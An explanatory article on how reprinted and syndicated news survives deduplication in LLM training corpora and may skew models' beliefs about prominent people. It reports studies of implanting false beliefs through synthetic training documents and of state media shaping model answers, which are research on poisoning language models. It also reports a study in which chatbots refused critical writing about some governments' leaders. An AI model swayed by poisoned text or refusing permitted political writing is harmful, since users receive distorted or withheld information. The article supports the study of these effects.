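# How Copied News Affects What Language Models Believe About Prominent People

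## What does it mean for copied news to skew a model's beliefs?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Companies train these models on enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, including news. The same news story can appear in many places because agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell it to many outlets, newspapers under one owner share articles, and other websites copy what they find. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. A remark by a president or a film star can therefore enter a model's training text many times, even if only one reporter heard it. Researchers have so far only partly answered whether the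 extra copies change what the model later tells people.

### How copies gain weight in training

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes training in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the developer gives the model the opening of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text used in this phase is the pretraining corpus. The second phase, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant, typically by having people rate alternative answers and training the model towards the kind they prefer.

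Pretraining has no step that asks where a passage came from. He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, write its goal as a sum over documents:

L = Σ log P(x | Θ)

Here x is a document, Θ stands for the model's parameters, and P(x | Θ) is the probability the model gives to that document. Training increases L, which is the same as decreasing the "training loss", the same sum with a minus sign. A story that occurs fifty times in the corpus has fifty terms in the sum, so it contributes 50 · log P(x | Θ). Deduplication removes repeated text before training, which is equivalent to giving one copy a weight of 1 and the rest 0.

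Fifty times as many terms doesn't mean fifty times the effect, though. Once a model predicts a text well, the text's log-probability is close to its maximum of zero, so the model learns little from further copies. Experiments also show that the effect of repetition is far from proportional. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at a tenth of the training text and varied only the number of repeats. The damage was worst at an intermediate number, where the largest model did only as well as one trained without repetition using two-thirds of the computing power. The kind of text matters too. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that mathematics could be repeated four times with little harm, while results on Wikipedia text got much worse after two repetitions. Both experiments are reasons not to assume that the effect grows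 in proportion to the number of copies, but they measure how well a model predicts text and don't show how fifty reprints change an answer about a politician.

### One quote, from the reporter to the chatbot

Odile Marsh, a fictional film star turned governor, tells a news agency reporter after a debate, "Half the lakes in this state are dead." In this example, the true figure is a tenth.

The agency sends the story to its client papers. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) explains that in the United States, agency staff have edited such stories, local bureaus may have edited them again, and newspapers have cut them to fit the space. So forty papers each print a slightly different version of the Marsh story. A few aggregator sites copy those versions, and a rival newsroom reports the quote in its own words without calling anyone.

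Later a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, collects many of these pages for a public archive such as Common Crawl, and it may collect the same page again for the next snapshot. A model developer takes the archive, removes pages that look like junk, and runs software that groups near-identical documents and keeps one from each group. Rewrites can slip past this software, as Metales and colleagues found when they tested a detector on machine-written ones. The developer pretrains a model on what is left. Once post-training is done, a student asks the chatbot how healthy the lakes in Marsh's state are, and it answers that about half of them are dead.

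For copying to be the reason for that answer, each of these links has to hold:

1. Outlets reprinted or rewrote the story.
2. The crawler collected the copies, and not just the original.
3. Several copies survived the cleaning, or the developer deliberately put repetition back in.
4. Those copies moved the model's parameters further than one copy would have.
5. The change carried over to questions worded quite unlike the article.
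6. The change outlasted post-training, and the chatbot answered from its training and not from a page it had just looked up.

If the cleaning software left one copy of the story in the training data, the model trains on it as if the other thirty-nine newspapers had never printed it. Most studies test one, perhaps two, of the links between copied news and a model's beliefs.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the whole chain in *State media control influences large language models*. They found text matching Chinese state-coordinated news in an open training corpus, and they got commercial models to complete distinctive phrases from such news. They then further pretrained a small open model on such news, after which its answers became more favourable to China's government. Finally, they compared commercial models' answers in different languages. They write that no single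 piece of this evidence is decisive, and they base their argument on how the pieces fit together. The study is good evidence that what the press prints can influence a chatbot's answers. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of copying itself, because the pretraining experiment compared different kinds of Chinese text, not a corpus full of reprints with the same corpus containing each article once.

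When a developer publishes its training text, outsiders can directly check some of the early links in the chain from copied news to a model's beliefs. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces a model's output back to its training text. A match would show that the Marsh quote was in the training text, but not that the fortieth copy affected what the model believes.

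### Four effects that are easy to confuse

The copies of the Marsh story could affect a model in four ways. The model might recite her sentence word for word, which is called memorization. It might rank her among the country's most important governors because her name appears so often. How often a person, quote or claim appears in the training data is usually called exposure. The model might also believe that half the lakes are dead. Finally, it might write about her in a warmer or colder tone, which researchers measure as favourability.

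A model that recites the sentence and attributes it to Marsh has made no mistake, since she did say it. It may or may not also treat the sentence as true. A model could also come to believe the claim about the lakes from many rewrites without ever reproducing a line of them.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that bears on this gap. The researchers trained models further on machine-written documents that supported a false claim, keeping the number of documents at 40,000 but varying how much they differed from one another. Variety made little difference when the models were asked about the claim directly, but it made a large difference to whether they used the claim in reasoning about related things. Paraphrases of a single text did poorly on that second test, and reprints of a wire story are closer to paraphrases than to varied documents. We shouldn't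 assume the result carries over to ordinary pretraining, but if it does, heavy syndication might produce models that repeat a claim when asked about it and don't use it otherwise.

The same work distinguishes how prominent a topic is in a model's responses from whether the model believes a claim about it. Some of the models brought up the implanted topic in conversations only distantly related to it. When the researchers asked a model which *false* claim it had recently learned, and then which *true* one, it named the implanted topic about equally often, so the topic's prominence did not show whether the model believed the claim. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, suggest that models may also mistake frequency for merit, for instance by preferring Leonardo da Vinci to Raphael because more text mentions Leonardo. They present this as a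 prediction from their theory that has not yet been tested extensively.

Tone also differs from exposure. A governor on trial for bribery gets a great deal of coverage, most of it hostile, so exposure and favourability can move in opposite directions. Post-training also affects tone directly, so a chatbot trained to be even-handed may speak politely of somebody even if most of its training text about them is hostile.

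### What counts as a belief

Some researchers doubt that language models believe anything, because they think the models only predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth, at least in some domains some of the time. A model might also track the truth because doing so helps it predict words. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes belief from other states by its standard of correctness, which is truth, so a false belief is defective. By contrast, a memorized quotation is not defective just because the speaker was wrong.

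For practical purposes, a model believes a claim if it consistently treats the claim as true across differently worded questions. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a behavioural definition like this, taken from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, turn the idea into a number. They pair a true answer with a plausible false one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France, and compute

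ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

If the model gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Marseille 0.2, the difference in log probability is log 3, or about 1.1. Any positive value means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. The measure can show this gap shrinking before the model's answer changes. They apply it to many versions of each question, written in the style of news, forums or encyclopedias, and as direct questions or blanks to fill. The wording matters because it can change how a model responds. After training on false claims, one of their models answered "ball" when asked directly what hockey players hit, but often gave malformed answers when told to reply in a fixed format.

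Slocum and colleagues require more than consistent answers before they count a model as believing a claim. After training a model to hold that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), they asked it to write software for a smart oven and checked whether the code used the false temperature. They also had a second model argue against the claim over several turns. Finally, they used probes, which are small separate programs trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true or false. These tests can disagree. For example, a model trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. Probe results also need careful interpretation, because a probe may separate implanted facts from genuine ones by some quirk of the training documents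 unrelated to disbelief.

### Skewed compared with what?

Every corpus gives some people more space than others, so skew has to be measured against a baseline. A natural baseline is the same corpus with each story included only once. Skew is then the difference between the answers of a model trained on the original corpus and those of a model trained the same way on the deduplicated one.

Scholten and colleagues use a made-up example to show how counting repeated arguments can change which side has more. Three collections of text discuss whether a government should spend more on its military. All three contain the same four arguments in favour and the same two against, and four other arguments against appear only once each. There are four distinct arguments for and six against, but if every appearance is counted, there are twelve for and ten against.

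The formal model for such comparisons comes from Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They define the memorization of a text x as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

They estimated it by training 400 small models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of the documents. A news report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. A stock-options notice with many nearly identical versions scored only about 0.04, because the model predicts it well from the other versions when one is removed. Removing one reprint of the Marsh story would likewise change next to nothing, even if forty reprints together had changed the answer about the lakes. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) makes the related point that when near-duplicates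 exist, a document's effect on the model's prediction of that same document may not capture what the model has memorized. The baseline therefore has to collapse all the copies at once. It should also replace the deleted text with other text, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of a smaller corpus.

Deciding which reports count as one story is difficult. If two reporters each heard Marsh speak and wrote about it, their reports are independent and the baseline should keep both. Metales and colleagues distinguish the similarity of two texts, the dependence of one on the other, the independence of their sources, and the truth of the claim. Their software measures similarity and estimates dependence, so any baseline built in practice will be approximate.

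Nor is skew the same as error. Had Marsh been right about the lakes, the copies would have pushed the model towards the truth.

### The case for letting copies count

Counting each story once also loses information. If forty editors ran an agency story, each judged that readers ought to know about it, and a single copy doesn't show how many made that judgement.

People who build training corpora have found some support for this. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a web corpus in more than a thousand languages. Its builders kept one document from each group of near-duplicates, then repeated it up to ten times depending on the size of the group. Models trained on the result did better on benchmarks. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) suggests that heavy deduplication may remove meaningful signals in how often a document naturally occurs. *K2-V2* (2025) repeated web documents three to ten times depending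 on the number of duplicates, but called duplication "only an indirect indicator of quality".

Other papers found the opposite, or found that the pattern has a limit. *BaichuanSEED* (2024) found that web pages that occurred more often were more likely to harm the model. In *FineWeb2* itself, the relation is U-shaped for most of the languages checked. The quality filters removed more of the uncopied text and more of the most heavily copied text than of the text in between. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, caps the weight of very large groups of copies because they are likely to be spam or boilerplate.

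All this evidence concerns models' general quality. A model may score better because copied pages tend to be better written, even if its beliefs about public figures are no more accurate. The number of pages in a group of copies is also a poor measure of how many editors chose to run a story, since one owner can put it into dozens of papers with one decision. The analysis for *K2-V2* found that small groups were typically versions of one page that changed over the years, such as a staff list, while groups of a thousand or more usually held disclaimers and other templates.

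Even a perfect tally of copies would be evidence of a story's importance, not its truth. Forty editors thought a governor's remark about the number of lakes was worth printing, but probably none of them checked the number. The counterview is therefore strongest on how prominent a person should be in a model, since a corpus that keeps only one copy of each story could understate the attention that person received. It gives almost no reason for a model to treat the claim as more believable because it was copied forty times.

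## How much news is copied, and about whom?

The Marsh example used a made-up number, forty papers printing one agency story. Researchers have counted real copies in recent web news and in old newspapers, but they know much less about whether outlets copy stories about famous people more than other stories.

### The routes from one outlet to the next

The best-known form of copied news is wire copy, the agency stories that client outlets print. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* describes how American wire services distributed stories by their member newspapers as well as by their own bureaus, so a small paper's report could appear in many others.

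Outlets under one owner share articles too. Through syndication, outlets run licensed material from elsewhere, such as a column, a public-radio feature or a CNN report that affiliated stations carry. An organisation that wants coverage sends newsrooms the same press release and hopes some will print it. Aggregators republish other outlets' articles. Scrapers, programs that copy web pages automatically, often do the same without permission.

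### One story in July 2026

A single story can take several of these routes in one day. The Associated Press sent *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) to clients on 16 July 2026. It reports a study by the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta set up to review its decisions about content. The Board asked ten commercial language models to write political criticism, such as pamphlets and limericks, and they refused more often when the target was a restrictive government. The story opens by reporting that Anthropic's Claude would write a critical pamphlet about Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

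At least eight outlets put the story on their websites that day. Among them were the Long Island newspaper Newsday, ABC News (2026), the Georgia radio station WGAU (2026) and the Canadian business channel BNN Bloomberg (2026). Their texts match almost word for word, apart from details like these:

| Outlet | Headline | Credit | On the AI companies' response to the Board's study |
|---|---|---|---|
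| Newsday | Agency's wording | The Associated Press | Nothing |
| ABC News | Shortened, with "govt" | Didi Tang, Associated Press | The agency has emailed several companies |
| WGAU | Agency's wording | Didi Tang, Associated Press | The agency has emailed several companies |
| BNN Bloomberg | Agency's wording | The Associated Press | The agency emailed them and got no immediate replies |

The last column suggests that the agency updated the story during the morning and that outlets kept whichever version they had taken. BNN Bloomberg also added "U.S." before "President Donald Trump", presumably for its Canadian readers. Other differences come from the websites. ABC's page has links within the story to unrelated news about Iran and a senator's death, and Newsday's has a newsletter ad.

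Some other copies are harder to recognise. WCBI (2026), a television station in Mississippi, began the story with "Sources from Associated Press say", listed the author as "WCBI News" and filed it under local news. The San Diego station KGTV got it through its owner, Scripps, with a new headline, *Chatbots could be at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026). KLKN in Nebraska received its copy through an automatic feed, with the author listed as "Rayos Syndication User". The Winnipeg Free Press printed Tang's story (2026) behind a paywall, so a crawler without a subscription would collect only the opening paragraph and a lot of menus and other text from the page layout.

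Web pages can declare a "canonical" address, which identifies the main version of a text for search engines. KLKN's page points to the Associated Press, KGTV's to Scripps News and BNN Bloomberg's to CTV News. A developer could use these declarations to find some copies but would miss others, because Newsday, ABC News, WGAU and WCBI each declare their own page to be the main version.

Newsday's copy includes a suggestion from Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning specialist at Esade Business School in Barcelona. He said developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. Developers would first have to find the copies.

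### Counting copies in 200,000 articles

Metales and colleagues drew their 200,000 English articles at random from CC-News, a collection of news pages that Common Crawl gathers. The articles came from 6,877 outlets and dated from 2017 to 2019. To compare two articles, the researchers cut the first 2,000 characters of each into overlapping five-word sequences and estimated what is known as the Jaccard similarity:

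J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of five-word sequences that occur in both articles divided by the number that occur in at least one. A small edit, such as BNN Bloomberg's added "U.S.", barely lowers J. A 300-word passage has 296 five-word sequences. Inserting one word breaks four of them and creates five new ones, so if no sequence repeats, the two versions share 292 out of 301, and J is 0.97. Metales and colleagues linked articles from different outlets when J was about 0.6 or more, then joined the linked articles into copy chains.

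The detector linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy at another outlet. These formed 12,243 chains:

| Outlets in the chain | Chains | Share of chains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,550 | 62% |
| 3–5 | 3,858 | 32% |
| 6–10 | 670 | 5% |
| 11–50 | 165 | 1% |

So most copying in the sample was small in scale. Hundreds of outlets rarely print the same remark, although they are more likely to do so for a story about a president than for one about a town council.

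To find out why the texts matched, the researchers labelled 150 of the linked pairs:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Wire copy | 52 |
| Same owner | 40 |
| Syndication | 22 |
| Press release | 8 |
| Aggregator | 1 |
| Detector error | 27 |

Syndication and sharing among one owner's titles together account for 62 pairs, more than the 52 from agency stories, which are what most people think of as copied news. The categories overlap, since papers in one group may all carry the same agency story. An AI assistant drafted the labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and they agreed on whether a pair was a real copy in all 100 cases but on the exact category in only 84. The single aggregator pair doesn't show that aggregators and scrapers are rare on the web, because CC-News collects news sites and may leave out many sites that copy from them.

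### Why the true share is probably higher

Metales and colleagues call 18.9% a lower bound, mainly because their sample held only about 28% of the articles in the corpus. If an article has one copy in the corpus, the chance that the copy is also in the sample is 28%, so the detector usually has nothing to match the article with. If the article has nine copies, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.72⁹, or about 95%. The stories the detector misses therefore mostly have one or two copies. It usually finds widely copied stories but underestimates the length of their chains. A chain of 50 outlets in the sample would correspond to roughly 180 in the corpus.

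The detector also misses reworded copies. In a test, it found 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited the way client papers do, by cutting the agency credit, the first line and the last 30%. It found none of the rewrites by three language models, which produced 200 each. Journalists also reword stories. The researchers separately collected pairs of reports that seemed to cover the same event in different words, and two researchers agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports and that 63 shared a source, such as an agency story or press release. These pairs were selected for a test, so the proportion doesn't describe news in general, but they do show that many reports that share a source have little matching text.

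The detector's errors have the opposite effect. All 27 came from boilerplate, such as login pages, paywall notices and report templates. Correcting for them proportionally would lower the share of linked articles from 18.9% to about 15.5%, but that correction is probably too large. When the researchers removed every line that occurred in at least 20 articles, most of the errors disappeared and the share was still 18.9%. The share also changed little with the threshold, from 19.9% at 0.5 to 17.4% at 0.7.

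The age of the articles is a bigger limitation. They were published before any website could use a chatbot to reword a story in seconds. If such rewriting is now common, the share of news that depends on another outlet's work could have risen while the share that a text-matching detector can find stayed the same or fell.

### Older counts from newspapers

Metales and colleagues summarise two earlier British studies of copied news. Clough and colleagues (2002) built a corpus called METER to measure how newspapers reused stories from the Press Association, the national agency, and the reuse ranged from verbatim reprints to heavy rewriting. Lewis and colleagues (2008) found that most articles in their study of UK national newspapers relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material. That share is far higher than 18.9%, probably because Lewis and colleagues also counted articles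 that reword a press release so thoroughly that no five-word sequence survives.

*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* reports that wire and syndicated material once made up over half the content of local newspapers in the United States. Its annotators reviewed every front-page article from 973 newspapers on four days between 1930 and 1974. On the three days used as the test set, 43% of the articles came from the same original as at least one other article, with about five printings of each original. Two printings of the same article had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.23 for five-word sequences, partly because newspapers cut the text and partly because scanning software misread words. A detector with a threshold of 0.6 would miss the typical pair. The problem should be smaller for web text, which has no scanning errors but still has cuts and local edits.

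Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Newswire*, applied similar methods to 138 million front-page articles from 1878 to 1977. They identified 2.7 million wire stories, which newspapers had printed 32.1 million times, or about twelve times each. That average is too high for wire stories in general, because they left out stories printed three times or fewer. McRae (2025), in *Southern Newswires*, looked at whole newspapers from the American South between 1960 and 1975 and found about 5.4 printings per story. Wire copy made up roughly 12% to 18% of all articles over the period. This share is lower than "over half", perhaps partly because McRae included inside pages and partly because the study mostly didn't count syndicated columns and features.

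These counts are historical, and applying them to the web would be a mistake. A newspaper that printed an agency story had to leave something else out. KLKN's website takes in agency stories automatically, so a story about the Oversight Board can appear there without anyone deciding that viewers in Nebraska should read it. The number of copies may have reflected the judgement of many editors when the stories were on front pages in 1955, but that argument is weaker for automatic feeds.

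### Do outlets copy famous people more?

Someone can appear in a lot of articles because reporters write a lot of separate stories about them, or because outlets copy each story many times:

appearances = distinct stories × average printings per story

Only the second factor concerns copying. A governor in forty separate stories appears as often as a governor in one story printed forty times, but deduplication would remove far more of the second governor's appearances.

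*Newswire* comes closest to measuring that second factor for a political leader. Dwight Eisenhower, the most-mentioned person in the collection, appears in 9,530 distinct stories, which newspapers printed an average of 33.7 times each. That makes about 321,000 printings, almost three times the roughly 112,000 there would have been at the average rate for all wire stories.

This comparison doesn't account for when the stories ran. Eisenhower was president from 1953 to 1961, and the collection peaks in the 1950s, when print news was at its height. More papers in the collection could therefore print any wire story from those years, whatever its subject. A fair test would compare stories about Eisenhower with other stories from the same months. The threefold difference is suggestive, but it's unclear how much of it would remain in such a test.

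Repeated quotations are another way to estimate how much news is copied and about whom, since each quotation has a speaker. In *Quootstrap*, Pavllo, Piccardi and West (2018) extracted 171,000 quotations from 3.8 million English news articles published in about a month of early 2011. Of these quotations, 91% appeared only once. They also checked 13 prominent people more closely, including Angela Merkel, Sarah Palin, Charlie Sheen and Roger Federer. These people's 1,722 different quotations appeared 3,620 times, or 2.1 times each on average.

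For quotations in general to reach the same average, the 9% that appeared more than once would have needed to appear about 13 times each. That seems unlikely, because the most widely reported quotation of the month, Dmitry Medvedev's statement that the Moscow airport bombing was a terror attack, reached only 34 websites. So the quotations of prominent people probably recurred more often. But the evidence is weak because the two counts used different methods, nine of the 13 people were politicians, and Pavllo and colleagues had first deleted articles with identical contents, which removed the most obvious copies.

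Articles can also share a quotation without copying one another. When a president speaks at a press conference, thirty reporters may each write down the same sentence, but less prominent people rarely draw that many. This will explain part of any difference in how often famous and obscure speakers' quotations are repeated, and a count of repeated quotations can't separate it from reprinting.

*Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* (Schlessinger, Bennet and colleagues, 2025) tried to detect copying through timing. The study collected 618,328 quotations from European and Russian news articles published in 2018 and 2019, and looked for cases in which one outlet used a quotation after another had. News agencies such as Reuters, Agence France-Presse and the Russian agency TASS had the most influence on what others quoted. Western outlets tended to pick up pro-American quotations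 from Russian media, and Russian outlets tended to pick up pro-Russian ones from Western media, so copying can change the balance of what a leader appears to have said, as well as the amount. The method gives less weight to quotations that many outlets used, since these may simply have been newsworthy. That is reasonable for measuring influence between outlets, but it plays down the quotations that matter most for famous speakers.

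Other quotation research has mostly treated copies as a nuisance. *QUOTUS* (2015), a study of how the media quoted political speech, kept only the earliest article from each set of duplicates so that every remaining quotation would reflect an outlet's own choice. Pavllo and colleagues point out that Memetracker and NIFTY, which followed quotations across thousands of websites, did not record who was speaking.

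Quotebank, a collection of quotations from English-language news, records each quotation's speaker and its repeats. Vuković, Arora and colleagues (2022) built a search tool for it in *Quote Erat Demonstrandum*. Čuljak, West and colleagues (2025) used it in *Quotegraph* to map who mentions whom among 528,000 people. Sportspeople were the largest group in that network, and politicians were the most central. *Quotatives Indicate Decline in Objectivity in U.S. Political News* (2022) found that Donald Trump was the most quoted speaker in its data. These results show who gets attention, which is mostly the first factor in the formula. They don't give the number of copies per quotation for people at different levels of fame.

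Nobody appears to have measured how often news about celebrities outside politics is copied. *Newswire* lists actors and baseball players among the common occupations of the people it identifies, though well behind politicians and military officers, and it doesn't report how often newspapers reprinted stories about them. No published count confirms that a film star's remark spreads further than a mayor's, though that is plausible. Quotebank contains most of the data needed to measure this, because it records the addresses of all the articles that carried each quotation. Dividing the total appearances of a speaker's quotations by the number of distinct quotations would give a repetition rate. Comparing the surrounding text would show which appearances were reprints and which came from reporters who had heard the remark themselves.

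## How many copies stay in the training data?

Developers remove most repeated text from a web crawl before they train on it. How many copies of a news story remain depends partly on the matching software and partly on choices developers make for reasons unrelated to news, such as whether to remove duplicates from each crawl separately.

### How the software finds near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find. The software turns each document into a short code, called a hash, and deletes any document whose hash matches an earlier one. But changing a single word changes the hash, so exact matching would keep both Newsday's and ABC's versions of the Associated Press story about chatbots.

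For near-copies, most developers use MinHash, a method from 1997 that estimates the Jaccard similarity J of two documents without comparing them directly. Direct comparison isn't practical at this scale. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, had 23 billion documents left when they reached this step, which makes almost 300 billion billion pairs. MinHash works like this:

1. Cut each document into overlapping sequences of a few words, called shingles.
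2. Use a hash function to give each shingle a number that looks random but is always the same for the same shingle. Keep only the document's smallest number.
3. Repeat this with many different hash functions. The list of smallest numbers is the document's signature.
4. Divide the signature into b bands of r numbers each. Treat two documents as near-copies if they agree on every number in at least one band.

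To see why this estimates J, take all the shingles that occur in either of two documents. Each of them is equally likely to have the smallest number. The documents' smallest numbers agree if that shingle occurs in both, and the share of shingles that occur in both is J. So any one number in the two signatures agrees with probability J, and a whole band agrees with probability J^r. The chance that at least one band agrees is therefore

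P(match) = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. To find near-duplicates, Penedo and colleagues used five-word shingles and 112 hash functions, arranged in 14 bands of 8. With these settings, two documents with a Jaccard similarity (J) of 0.75 have a 77% chance of matching, and two with a J of 0.85 have a 98.8% chance. RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus, used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20, which gives a sharper cut-off but takes much more computing power.

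### What a sidebar does to a match

Suppose two websites carry the same 600-word story, and each page also has 150 words of its own, such as links to other articles and a newsletter ad. The story has 596 five-word shingles, and each page adds 150 that the other lacks:

J = 596 / (596 + 150 + 150) ≈ 0.67

The chance of a match is about 42% with FineWeb's settings and about 12% with RefinedWeb's. With either, the software would keep both pages more often than not, even though the story is identical.

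Developers try to strip out this extra text first. Penedo and colleagues extracted the main text of each page with the program trafilatura, because Common Crawl's plain-text files kept too many menus. If only 50 extra words remain on each page, J rises to 0.86 and the chance of a match to 99%. The same amount of extra text lowers J more for short items, so 50 extra words on a 200-word news brief have the same effect as 150 on a 600-word story.

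MinHash pipelines usually join matching pairs of documents into groups. If A and B both match C, all three belong to one group, even if A and B don't match each other. The software therefore has more chances to link a page to a group when a story is widely copied. Among forty pages that carry the Marsh story, a page that fails to match one of the others will probably match another. FineWeb's software then keeps one random document from each group.

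Even so, some pages will match nothing. If the pages share only the story, a page can match another only through a band whose eight numbers all come from the story. In the example, each number comes from the story with probability 596/746, or about 0.8. All eight numbers in a band come from the story about 17% of the time, and about 92% of pages have at least one such band among their 14. The other 8% stay unmatched however many copies there are, so about three of the forty Marsh pages would survive in addition to the one kept from the group.

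Most of the copies that Metales and colleagues linked were more similar than this. In chains of three or more articles, the average similarity between articles was typically 0.95. However, that figure excludes any copies the detector missed and covers only the first 2,000 characters of each article.

### Reprints and rewrites

Metales and colleagues also used MinHash in the detector that linked 92% of edited reprints but none of the machine-written rewrites. To produce the rewrites, they asked the language models phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to retell each article as a different newspaper would, keeping every fact, name and number. All three models' rewrites typically shared almost no five-word sequences with the originals, and phi4's were about three-quarters as long as the originals.

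Putting various similarities into the formula with FineWeb's settings shows how quickly the chance of a match falls:

| Pair of texts | J | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-word passage, with and without one inserted word | 0.97 | Almost 100% |
| An article and its edited reprint (median in the test) | 0.81 | 94% |
| A 600-word story, with and without its last 30% | 0.70 | 56% |
| The same 600-word story on two pages with 150 extra words each | 0.67 | 42% |
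| Two printings of one article in scanned 20th-century newspapers (average) | 0.23 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| An article and its rewrite by Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash (median) | 0.06 | About 1 in 400 million |

The third row suggests that 92% is too high for a training corpus. The detector in the test compared only the first 2,000 characters, while pipelines like FineWeb's compare whole documents. A 600-word story has roughly 3,600 characters, so a newspaper that drops the last 30% leaves the first 2,000 untouched. When the software compares the whole texts, the same cut lowers the chance of a match to 56%.

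Text matching also raises the share of rewrites among the remaining copies. If forty papers reprint the Marsh story and five newsrooms reword it, good cleaning leaves one reprint and five rewrites.

### Cleaning each snapshot separately

Penedo and colleagues first applied MinHash to all 96 snapshots together, starting with the newest and removing from each older snapshot whatever matched a newer one. This reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. To their surprise, a model trained on the result did little better than one trained without deduplication.

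To find the reason, they trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot. One used the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept, and the other used the text it had removed, after that text was deduplicated on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text, which matched nothing in the later crawls, had more ads and incoherent lists of keywords. When they deduplicated each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained and the models improved. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing groups of fewer than about a hundred can do harm. Nearly all the copy chains that Metales and colleagues found were far smaller than that.

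A story can reappear in FineWeb with every crawl. In one experiment, keeping only one document per web address removed another 71.5% of the tokens. Not all of that text was repetition, because some pages, such as home pages, will have changed between crawls. The researchers decided against this step because it made the models worse.

This kind of repetition depends more directly on crawling than on reprinting. If the software links every copy, one copy of a story remains in each snapshot that contains it, whether the story was on one website or a hundred. The reprinted story still has an advantage because it is likely to be in more snapshots. In an invented example, each page has a one-in-ten chance of being in any given snapshot. Over twenty snapshots, the story on one site leaves about two copies and the story on a hundred sites leaves twenty. The reprinted story's advantage therefore falls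 from 100 to 1 on the web to 10 to 1 in the corpus.

Other developers split a corpus into parts, called shards, because comparing everything at once takes too much computing power. Copies in different shards are never compared with each other. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the widely used DCLM corpora, checked several finished datasets for remaining near-copies. The project had deduplicated its own version of RefinedWeb with MinHash in 16 shards, but a single pass over the whole dataset would still have removed 45% of its documents.

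### Repeating documents by copy count

A developer can also remove nearly all the copies and then deliberately put some repetition back. The builders of *FineWeb2*, which covers languages other than English, cleaned all the snapshots of each language together but recorded how many documents each group had contained. They cite an earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues (2024) with hand-picked weights, which *K2-V2* also uses:

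| Copies found | Times the document appears in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2–5 | 3 |
| 6–100 | 5 |
| 101–1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

Under this scheme, a story with 300 copies counts eight times as much as an uncopied one, instead of 300 times. But a document with two copies appears three times, more often than in the raw crawl. Most of the copy chains that Metales and colleagues found had only two outlets, so the scheme can amplify the most common kind of copied news while greatly reducing the weight of the most widely copied stories. In the *K2-V2* mix, about two-thirds of the English web text comes from documents with at least two copies, and only about 0.6% from documents with more than a hundred. The copy counts include repeated crawls of the same page, so they don't show how much of the text was reprinted elsewhere.

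FineWeb2 argues that the hand-picked weights may not suit other corpora, because group sizes depend on how large a corpus is. It also objects that they favour the most duplicated pages, which it found to be generally of lower quality. It therefore based its weights on the share of documents its quality filters removed from each group size. The size with the lowest share got a weight of 10, every size with a share above the overall average got 1, and the rest got something in between. A story with 300 copies could thus appear ten times in one language and once in another.

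*xGen-small Technical Report* criticises developers who leave repetition in their data through incomplete cleaning, because this disguises a decision about what the model reads as a technical step. Its pipeline records how many copies of a document exist and how many snapshots and domains contain it, and uses such counts alongside automatic ratings of the text as signs of quality. It also keeps several versions from each group of copies, so that a document chosen for repetition needn't have the same wording each time.

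The number of domains carrying a story measures reprinting better than the number of copies, because it doesn't rise when a crawler revisits the same page. Shared ownership of domains still inflates it. A developer could use these counts to give syndicated stories less weight, but xGen-small's developers use them to find documents worth keeping.

### Why developers want some repetition

*LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an earlier model from the K2 project, lists several reasons why a web page might have many copies. Its text may be a common template, a crawler may have collected it repeatedly, or people may have reposted it because they thought it was good. Developers want to keep the signal from reposting without the effects of templates and repeated crawling.

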